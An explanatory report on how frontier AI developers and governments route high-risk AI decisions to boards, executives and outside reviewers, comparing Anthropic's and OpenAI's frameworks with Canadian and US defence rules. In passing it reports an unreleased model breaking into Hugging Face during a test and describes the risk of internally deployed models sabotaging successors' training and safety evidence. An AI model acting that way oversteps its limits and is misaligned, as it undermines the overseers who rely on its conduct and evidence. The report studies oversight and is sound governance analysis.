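# Board approval and external review of high-risk AI systems: escalation rules and accountability

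## What it means to send an AI decision to the board or to outsiders

In AI governance, escalation means moving a decision about a possibly dangerous system from the team that would normally make it to someone more senior or more independent, such as the chief executive, the board of directors, an outside reviewer or a government body. An escalation rule is a written rule that requires this move when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. For example, a rule might bar the product team from releasing a model on its own authority if tests show that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

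Only a few companies face such decisions about the most dangerous AI systems. These are frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the largest and most capable general-purpose models. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year.

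### The decisions at stake

Four decisions about a model matter here. The earliest is whether to continue a training run. A model gains abilities while it trains, and long before any customer sees it a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. OpenAI (2023), in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, therefore set one limit for releasing a model and another for developing it further. On a scale of low, medium, high and critical risk, the company could release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower. It could go on developing one whose remaining risk was high, but not critical. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse, theft or unwanted behaviour.)

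Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. Although no outsider uses the model at this stage, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) places the near-term risk of sabotage by an AI system mainly inside AI companies, where a heavily used model could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

The next decision is whether to release the model to the public. After release, the decision whether to keep it available comes up again whenever someone discovers that the model can do more than the tests showed or that users have found a way around its safeguards.

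Of the four, release is the one people notice, because it has a date and someone in the company badly wants it to happen. The others can happen by default, because a training run continues unless someone stops it and a released model stays on sale. A rule that covers only "launches" will miss them. California's legislators faced a similar problem. They defined "deploy" to cover only making a model available to third parties, so they had to name extensive internal use separately.

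### The board and the management

Management, made up of the chief executive, the other executives and the people who report to them, runs the company from day to day. The board of directors sits above management and, in most companies, appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, describes the board's work in its corporate governance principles as guiding strategy, monitoring management and answering to the company and its shareholders. Some countries split these functions between a management board of executives and a supervisory board of non-executives. Others, such as the United States, have a single board that can include both. A board in either system may delegate a defined part of its work, such as the accounts or safety, to a committee of a few directors.

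Most directors of a large company do not work there. Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index*, an executive-search firm's survey of the large listed companies in the S&P 500, reports an average board of 10.7 directors, 86% of them independent under stock-exchange rules. These boards met an average of 7.1 times in 2025, or about once every seven weeks, including telephone meetings. The average was 8.1 a decade earlier. About a third of the boards met five times or fewer, while one met 28 times. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* attributes extra meetings to events such as an investigation, a big merger or the sudden exit of a chief executive. A board can therefore move fast when it has a reason to, but someone has to tell it about that reason. Spencer Stuart's survey is only a rough guide to AI developers, because in 2025 the S&P 500 included Alphabet, Google's parent, but neither Anthropic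 nor OpenAI.

Spencer Stuart found that 45% of utilities and 43% of energy companies had a standing committee on environment, health and safety, compared with 1% of information technology companies. An audit committee may well oversee these risks at the other 99%, but it also has to oversee the accounts.

All this leaves directors dependent on management for what they know, since they do not test models themselves. People who work for the chief executive condense thousands of test results into a technical report, then a summary, then a few slides and twenty minutes of a meeting. In 2023, OpenAI tried to deal with part of this by promising its directors a monthly risk report and the relevant documents without their having to ask. Not having to ask is important because directors can hardly request documents they have not been told about.

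### Approval, consultation and notification

A company can involve its board in a decision in three ways. Approval means the decision cannot go ahead without the board's consent. Consultation means the decision-maker must hear the board first but is free to disagree. Notification means the decision-maker tells the board about the decision, often afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to start selling a model on Tuesday. Its testers have found that the model can coach a beginner through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. A filter blocks such requests, but hired testers got past it twice in a month. The chief executive thinks the filter is good enough. The board's safety committee, looking at the same evidence, would rather wait six weeks for a better filter.

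If the rule requires the committee's approval, the model does not go on sale on Tuesday. The chief executive can return with a stronger filter or a better argument, but she cannot launch without the committee's consent. If the rule requires only consultation, she must listen to the directors before Tuesday but can then launch anyway. Their objection may persuade her to start with a few vetted customers, and if it doesn't, there is at least a record that she knew of it. If the rule requires only notification, sales begin on Tuesday and the committee receives a memo on Thursday. The directors can still press for withdrawal, and the full board can dismiss her, but by then customers have built products on the model. If the company had published the weights for anyone to download, it could not withdraw them.

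The same people with the same evidence and opinions can produce a six-week delay, a narrower launch, or a full launch followed by an argument, depending on whether the rule requires the board's approval, consultation or notification. Written policies often blur these differences. A good way to classify a real rule is to ask what happens if the board does nothing, for example because the committee cannot find a time to meet. The launch does not happen if the rule requires approval, but it goes ahead if the rule requires only notification. If the rule requires consultation, the outcome depends on whether the drafters specified how long the executive must wait.

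By that test, the arrangement OpenAI described in 2023 did not require board approval. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the decision by default. The board had real power to reverse it and order a different course, but if the directors stayed silent, the release went ahead. An internal Safety Advisory Group was supposed to assess each case beforehand, but leadership could decide without it because the company did not want the group to be able to "filibuster".

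One body can also have different roles in different decisions. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that elects some of the directors. The Trust approves the choice of outside reviewers, and the company consults the board on that choice. Readers therefore learn very little from the claim that a company "involves its board" unless they know which decision the board is involved in and how.

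### Responsibility and accountability

Escalation rules also depend on the difference between being responsible for a task and being accountable for its outcome. The engineer who tests a model is responsible for testing it properly, while the person accountable for the release has to explain it afterwards and bear the consequences if it was a mistake. A company can divide responsibility among many people who all do their part well and still release something it should not have. Accountability is useful only if the person who holds it had the authority to stop the release.

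Financial auditing is an older example. An outside auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them, but under the OECD principles the auditor's report should acknowledge that the accounts are still management's responsibility. ("Responsibility" here is closer to what this report calls accountability; real documents use the two words loosely.) Similarly, an outside expert who reviews an AI developer's evidence is responsible for the quality of the review, but the developer still answers for the release. What a court would require of individual directors is a separate, narrower question.

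An accountable person also needs time, information and the power to refuse. Someone who receives sixty pages at midnight before a nine o'clock launch, and has no authority to delay it, is accountable in little more than name.

### Two purposes that can conflict

Companies escalate decisions for two reasons. The first is to get a better decision, because the product team has a deadline and months of work invested, and people without that stake may weigh the danger more impartially. The second is to ensure that someone with standing answers for the result, so that staff, shareholders and the public know whose decision it was.

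These purposes often call for different people. The people who best understand what a model can do tend to be testers and researchers in fairly junior positions, while those who can answer for the company are at the top and know the model from presentations. Sending a decision upwards can therefore make it more accountable but less informed. It can also cause delay, which is a serious problem when the decision is whether to shut down a model that is already doing damage.

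Efforts to improve decisions can also weaken accountability. A company will add reviewers because each may catch something the others missed. But each reviewer also gives the others someone to blame, and when everyone has taken part, it is hard to find the person who decided. Suppose that in the invented case the committee does approve the launch, and the virus coaching then leads to a real attack. The chief executive can say that the board agreed, the directors that they relied on the test report, and the testers that nobody asked them whether to launch.

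A board's main job is to monitor management, but a director who voted to release an AI system must later judge whether management was right to propose it. The OECD principles list self-review, or checking one's own work, among the threats to an auditor's independence, and the director is in much the same position. This is a reason to be selective about which decisions go to the board, and to record who decided and who disagreed. It is probably not a reason to keep boards out of the gravest decisions, because a board that only receives memos has little influence over them.

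### Where the practice came from

Boards have long approved mergers and budgets, but rules that tie decisions about AI models to tests for dangerous abilities were first published in autumn 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. A week later ARC Evals (now METR), a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). OpenAI released a beta version of its framework on 18 December. A developer's published policy on severe risks is now called a safety framework.

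Each framework centred on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it called for stronger safeguards or further review. METR gave the example of a model that could help to build biological weapons. Its developer would need to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the weights. If the developer could not keep users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it could and hold off developing further models with such abilities until its security improved.

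METR also asked for accountability, meaning ways for others to check that a developer was keeping its commitments and to criticise them. A developer might conclude that its own scaling was no longer safe but continue because it thought leaving the field to less careful rivals would be worse. METR said the developer should then tell its employees, its board and the state openly, and be "accountable for the decision to proceed". This kind of escalation does little to improve the decision, which the developer has already made. It mainly establishes who is responsible, although having to disclose the decision might make some executives hesitate.

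The early frameworks were voluntary, and METR wrote at the time that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The frameworks have also changed considerably. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Governments have taken up parts of the practice. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside assessment and for oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, but as Vellante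 (2026) points out in *The AI control gap*, it creates no public authority with mandatory access or penalties.

### The steps of an escalation

Companies differ in the details and sometimes change the order, but a full escalation runs roughly like this:

1. A trigger occurs. A test result crosses a capability threshold, say, or a team asks to release a new model.
2. Staff gather the evidence and write up the case, with a recommendation.
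3. People outside the product team look for weaknesses in it.
4. The executives decide, or settle what they will propose to the board.
5. The board or one of its committees approves, advises or simply receives the news, depending on the rule.
6. Outside reviewers examine the evidence. This may happen before the decision or some weeks after it, which makes a large difference to what their findings can change.
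7. The company gives the authorities whatever the law requires and waits for them where the law gives them a say.
8. The decision takes effect, usually with conditions, and somebody watches for signs that it was wrong. An incident can reopen it at any hour, and then the company needs a shorter route than this one.
9. If the system does harm, regulators, courts and shareholders go back through the record to find out who knew what and who could have refused.

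## Choosing which systems and decisions must be escalated

Directors can reject only the decisions that are escalated to them. If a decision doesn't meet any escalation trigger, it stays with the product team and its executives, and the board may never learn about it. Whoever writes the triggers therefore has a good deal of power over what happens later. A trigger can be based on the model's capabilities, doubts about its safeguards, its intended use, or the kind of argument the company relies on to justify proceeding. Many policies combine several of these.

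### Dangerous abilities and doubtful safeguards

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a company can set it and test for it early. Testers can measure a model's abilities while it is still training, and the company can write the threshold down long before it knows which model will reach it or how much money will depend on the test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set another at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company.

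A full assessment could take about a month, so Anthropic first used a quicker check to decide whether a model needed one. A model needed a full assessment if its "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms, was at least four times that of the last model fully assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order an assessment at any other time.

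Staff had to make a convincing case that the model was well below each threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed that threshold and strengthen the safeguards. This rule probably matters more than the exact wording of a threshold, because if someone had to prove that a model was dangerous, a company with weak tests would hardly ever escalate anything.

A capability threshold alone is a poor guide once a model is dangerous, because someone can find a way around its safeguards without any change in the model's abilities. Anthropic therefore also required staff to make a case for the safeguards. They had to show, among other things, that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that the company would find and repair breaches quickly. If they could not, the company would restrict the model's deployment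 and hold back further training.

Anthropic set no pass mark for these simulated attacks because the right mark would depend on how well it monitored users and how fast it could respond. That is reasonable engineering, but it leaves the people who run the test to judge whether the trigger for escalation has been met. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, hired testers got past the virus filter twice in a month. A trigger worded as "any success by testers" would escalate that launch, while "consistent success" might not.

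### Grading the use

For a government office that uses software to decide who gets a benefit, the software's abilities are nearly beside the point. A very simple formula can do serious harm if it refuses money to someone who needs it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* therefore sorts systems into four impact levels according to what their decisions do to people, communities and ecosystems. In the 2023 text, the level also determined how much outside checking a system needed and who had to approve it:

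| Impact level | Typical effects | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | None |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | Deputy head |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the senior official in charge of a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The department had to publish the expert review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system went into use. For levels II and III, the minimum in Government of Canada (2025) guidance was one expert, with more expected as the level rises. Under the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, experts can be academics, civil servants, contractors or researchers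 from unions or advocacy groups, if they can get the right security clearance. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability among the changes, so anyone copying the approval column should use the amended text.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, determines the level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points may take 15% off its risk score. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the maximum risk score, level II up to 50% and level III up to 75%.

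The deduction can change who must approve a system. If a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, it falls in level III. If its department earns 62 points for protective measures, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system in level II, where the 2023 text required no approval from the deputy head. The system may really have become safer, but the department filled in the form itself and knows where the boundary is.

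Canada also handles missing knowledge differently from Anthropic's 2025 policy. When officials do not know the answer to a question, the Government of Canada tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about protective measures, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but on questions about risk it gives a lower score to a department that knows little about its system. The department must publish its results, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

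An organization can also grade uses by category instead of by points. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires senior review of weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Department exempted several types, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. In an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review. The Deputy Secretary outranks the under secretaries who sit on the senior review, so a waiver requires approval from a higher level than theirs.

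Triggers of this kind suit an organisation that knows what it will use a system for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't score each use, because the model has thousands of uses and the developer will never hear about most of them. Developers therefore have good reason to base their triggers mainly on capabilities and safeguards, while the hospitals, ministries and armies that buy their models grade the uses.

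### The argument for going ahead

Anthropic has one escalation trigger that depends on how the company justifies a decision. The company periodically publishes a Risk Report, which assesses its models' risks and explains its decision to proceed. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about it afterwards. But if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the Board and the Trust must both approve the report.

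Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' systems already pose similar risks. The argument can be true and still lead to a bad outcome. If five companies each sell a model that is equally helpful to a bioterrorist, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change very little, so all five stay on sale. The argument also rests on guesses about rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards, and the people best placed to make those guesses usually want to keep up with the rivals. It therefore makes sense to ask someone with less stake in the competition to approve the argument.

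When Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead even "partly" by marginal risk, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Under version 3.4, partial reliance on marginal risk requires only these extra disclosures, not Board and Trust approval. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes that approval as following from partial reliance too.

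Whether the Board must approve the report depends on the word "major", which Anthropic does not define. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and is also one of the two people who can approve the report without the Board if "major" does not apply. After the executives have decided, directors receive the report and could object to the interpretation, and at least 200 employees see it without redactions and have a channel for reporting breaches.

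Anthropic has a better arrangement elsewhere in the same policy. The officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Trust can each decide on their own that a report's public version leaves out too much, and that decision can lead to an outside review. There is no obvious reason the company couldn't use the same arrangement to decide what counts as "major". It could also remove every passage in the report that refers to other developers and check whether the rest still justifies the decision. If it doesn't, the argument played a major role.

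A second gap concerns who must approve the analysis of a model released between Risk Reports. Anthropic ties the Board's approval to the Risk Report, which it issues every three to six months rather than with each new model. If a significantly more capable model is released between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, but it does not say whether the Board and the Trust must approve that analysis when it relies on marginal risk.

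### How wide to set a trigger

A trigger that misses no dangerous decision would have to escalate every decision. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a company makes 40 decisions a year about its models, 4 of which are dangerous. It can choose between a wide trigger and a narrow one.

| | Wide trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous decisions it catches | 90% | 70% |
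| Share of the other 36 it wrongly flags | 25% | 10% |
| Dangerous decisions that reach the board in a year | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Other decisions that reach the board | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Total that reach the board | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| Dangerous decisions it misses | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The wide trigger misses a dangerous decision about once every two and a half years, compared with about once every ten months for the narrow one. But it also sends directors 6.2 more cases a year, nearly eight for each additional dangerous one they see. A board that meets seven times a year, roughly the average for large American companies, would have almost two cases at every meeting instead of about one. If each case takes a director a full day to read and discuss, every director would need more than twelve working days a year to handle the cases from the wide trigger.

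That seems worth accepting to catch a possible catastrophe, provided that directors judge as well under the heavier load. If they refuse nine in ten of the dangerous cases they see under the narrow trigger, they stop 2.52 a year. If the wide trigger leads them to skim, or to grow used to false alarms, and they refuse only seven in ten, they still stop 2.52 a year. The wide trigger then adds no safety, and it makes nine harmless projects a year wait for the board instead of 3.6.

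Which trigger is better depends on how much harm a missed case would do. The wide trigger is easier to defend for a decision to publish a model's weights, which can't be undone, while the narrow one may be enough for a feature that the company can switch off in an hour. A company can also use a wide trigger for escalation to a committee and a narrow one for escalation from there to the board. This reduces the directors' workload, but it only helps if the committee has enough time and independence to review the cases that the board no longer sees.

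In practice, no company knows these percentages for its own decisions, because it doesn't learn which unescalated decisions were dangerous until something goes wrong. It can get a rough estimate by picking a few unescalated decisions at random each year and giving them the full review. If reviewers keep finding cases that should have been escalated, the trigger is too narrow.

### Ways past a trigger

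A threshold may be too vague for anyone to say whether a model has crossed it. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such a study ends.

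Exact tests go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic moved away from tests specified in advance because, as it explained in the change log to version 2.2, its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand. A company has to choose between an exact threshold, which takes little judgment to apply but eventually becomes irrelevant, and a vague one, which stays relevant but needs judgment every time. A vague threshold is workable if the company treats doubt as a reason to escalate, but without that rule it mostly helps people who want to launch.

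People can also divide one large decision into several small ones, sometimes without meaning to. Three updates that each multiply a model's effective compute by 1.6 add up to a factor of 4.1. If testers compared each update only with the one before it, none would come near a fourfold limit. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic measured from the last model that had a full assessment, so the third update would have crossed the limit. Anthropic still compares new models with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but it now asks whether the new model is "significantly more capable" and doesn't set a number. The same problem arises with access. A team might offer a model to fifty vetted customers, then to five thousand, then connect it to the internet, and describe each step as a modest extension of the last. Whoever receives the request should ask how much has changed in total since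 the last approval.

Internally deployed models can also escape escalation triggers, and Anthropic's rules cover them only in part. A Risk Report must include any internally deployed model that the company has determined could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Williams and Freund welcome these requirements, but the timing is less reassuring. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it concludes that a new model's risks go significantly beyond anything it has analysed publicly, and its staff may have been using the model for some time before it reaches that conclusion.

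The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applies its directive only to systems in production, which excludes test environments. That works for benefits software, which harms nobody until it handles a real claim. An AI developer that copied the rule would exempt its models before deployment, when they might be stolen or might tamper with their successors.

Finally, a system may change in the months after the board approves it, for example when engineers loosen a filter that annoys customers or give the model new tools. Anthropic promises that it will either keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Readers of the next report can therefore learn that a safeguard was weakened, but the people who relied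 on the old safeguard don't have to approve the change. Canada's written rule is stricter. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new impact assessment when a department significantly modifies a system, and this may move the system to a different level. Someone must still decide which changes are significant, and the safest course is to list some that always count, such as removing a safeguard named in the approval.

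### When the developer moves the threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can change it, and is most tempted to do so when a model is about to reach the threshold. Anthropic's 2026 revisions are the best-documented case.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, removed that threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the company kept only the more demanding of its two research thresholds, which is reached when a model can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The company also dropped its commitment to make an "affirmative case" at the lower threshold, explaining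 how it had brought the risk of models pursuing their own goals down to an acceptable level.

Anthropic revised the remaining threshold again in April, when version 3.1 clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall progress of AI capabilities, not in its researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, released in July, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also crossed if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing.

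Anthropic may have moved the threshold because its models were about to cross it, but the dates also fit the company's own explanation, that the old threshold failed because nobody could tell where it was. Anthropic did not simply drop the work that went with the threshold. On the same day in February, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports for its more capable future models because it no longer wanted to rely on its subjective assessments alone. But it could stop publishing these reports more quietly than it could drop a duty in its policy.

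Under the old procedure in version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the Board had to approve any change to the threshold itself. Other companies could avoid this odd split. Requiring the Board's approval gives some protection against changes made to suit a particular model, though directors may not know which model is about to benefit. A company could require management to tell them, and could also apply the old threshold to every model already in training when the change takes effect.

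The largest revision concerned what Anthropic would do if safeguards fell short. Under version 2.2, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If none were adequate, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as one that needed the higher security standard until that standard was in place. The company expected to need these stricter measures only rarely. A footnote said that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, the original version from 2023 had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

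Version 3.0 ended the commitment to pause unilaterally. One reason was the ambiguity described above, since a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade others to act. Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness, and it doubted that any company could meet the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the strictest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic's underlying argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

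Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its rivals. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if all the other developers at that level can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. These conditions are weak triggers because they require good evidence about the inside of other companies, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether they hold. Anthropic may also pause for any other reason and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it is not required to.

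Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They argue that ending the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and possibly regulators. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to others, and would have caused more alarm than a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies deployment. They add that Anthropic let people think the promise was firmer than the footnote made it, which has reduced trust in the company somewhat, and that competitors may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

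They nevertheless came to a more favourable view. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They point out that keeping both the promise and the footnote would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. This is a good point against the old policy, but the new one has a similar weakness. Executives now have an incentive to play down the role of marginal risk, because they need the consent of the Board and the Trust if they find that it played a major role but not if they find that it played a minor one.

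Williams and Freund suggest that the company also commit to getting Board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They think this would be a relatively small burden. Approval would then no longer depend on how executives described their reasons. It would again be difficult to tell whether a model is above the threshold, but the 2025 policy already had a workable answer, which was to treat any model as above the threshold until staff could show that it was below.

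## Taking a release decision up through the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for who writes up the evidence when a model meets a trigger, who looks for flaws in it, and who makes the decision. At both companies, executives make the final decision on a normal release, and directors hear about it or step in if they choose to. Two OpenAI decisions from 2026, one to release a model and one to hold a model back, show how much of the process an outsider can follow.

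### Which OpenAI rules are in force

OpenAI's procedure comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company last updated on 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

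OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still linked to the April 2025 update. On 29 September, the company issued guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify those practices, which may or may not be the new version. The April 2025 text is therefore the latest full published account of who decides, although staff may already follow newer rules.

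A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversees these risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 framework for details of how the company decides on deployments.

### From test results to the chief executive at OpenAI

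The 2025 framework has two capability thresholds in each area of risk. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

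OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model the framework covers. The testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, so the results come close to what a determined attacker could get out of the model. For each test, the company sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

OpenAI does not name the team that writes this report. The most likely candidate was its Preparedness team, but according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, OpenAI has dissolved that team and given its duties to other groups. If that is right, outsiders can't identify who now carries out the first step in the procedure.

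The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.

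The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction is sensible for most software reviews, but it puts some pressure on the group to find a way to let the launch proceed.

As in 2023, the final decision belongs to the chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, and so could apparently recommend a release over the other members' objections.

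Leadership can still decide without the group. In the hypothetical virus case, the group could recommend waiting for a better filter and the chief executive could launch anyway. But OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and its reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An executive who expects colleagues to read that the experts advised against a launch will probably think harder before overruling them.

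### What the board's committee can do

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The full Board has the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had described a slightly stronger arrangement. Leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches, with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

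The phrase "along with" leaves it unclear whether the committee can delay a launch by itself. It could mean that the committee and the board each have the power, or that they have to use it together. The 2025 framework doesn't settle the question, since it gives the board a power of reversal but doesn't mention delay. The difference matters most in the last few days before a launch. A few directors can hold a call the night before a release, but it is harder to assemble a full board that may not be due to meet for weeks.

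On either reading, the committee can intervene in a release, but the release doesn't need its approval. The directors can intervene only if they learn of the release in time, and OpenAI promised the briefings without saying how many days before a launch they would take place. The company reported that the committee had examined the safety criteria and test results for o1, a model from that September, but didn't report what the committee concluded or whether the review changed anything.

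It is also unclear how much control the committee has over the rules themselves. In 2024 OpenAI planned for the committee to approve an integrated framework with defined criteria for a successful launch. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to that framework and leadership decides on them in the usual way. The committee does see material updates to the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, but only "for oversight". OpenAI's executives can therefore apparently change the rules for their own decisions unless the Board intervenes, whereas Anthropic's executives need their Board's approval.

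### What "may be reviewed" leaves open

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a newer account of the company's process. It describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At every stage, the company judges whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for the access it will have. OpenAI writes that these judgments "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

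In a rule, "may" usually gives permission. Staff who have judged a model safe enough for the next stage can take that judgment to the group, but presumably don't have to. The word could also loosely describe what happens, with some determinations going to the group and others not. Either way, a model might move up a stage without the group seeing the case, and the sentence doesn't specify who picks the cases the group sees. If the people who made the determination pick them, the group will tend to miss the cases in which those people are confidently wrong.

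The wording also leaves out when the review happens, so a review the day after employees start using a model would still count. It is also unclear whether a model stays at its current stage when the group disagrees, and whether "may" applies to the committee's oversight as well.

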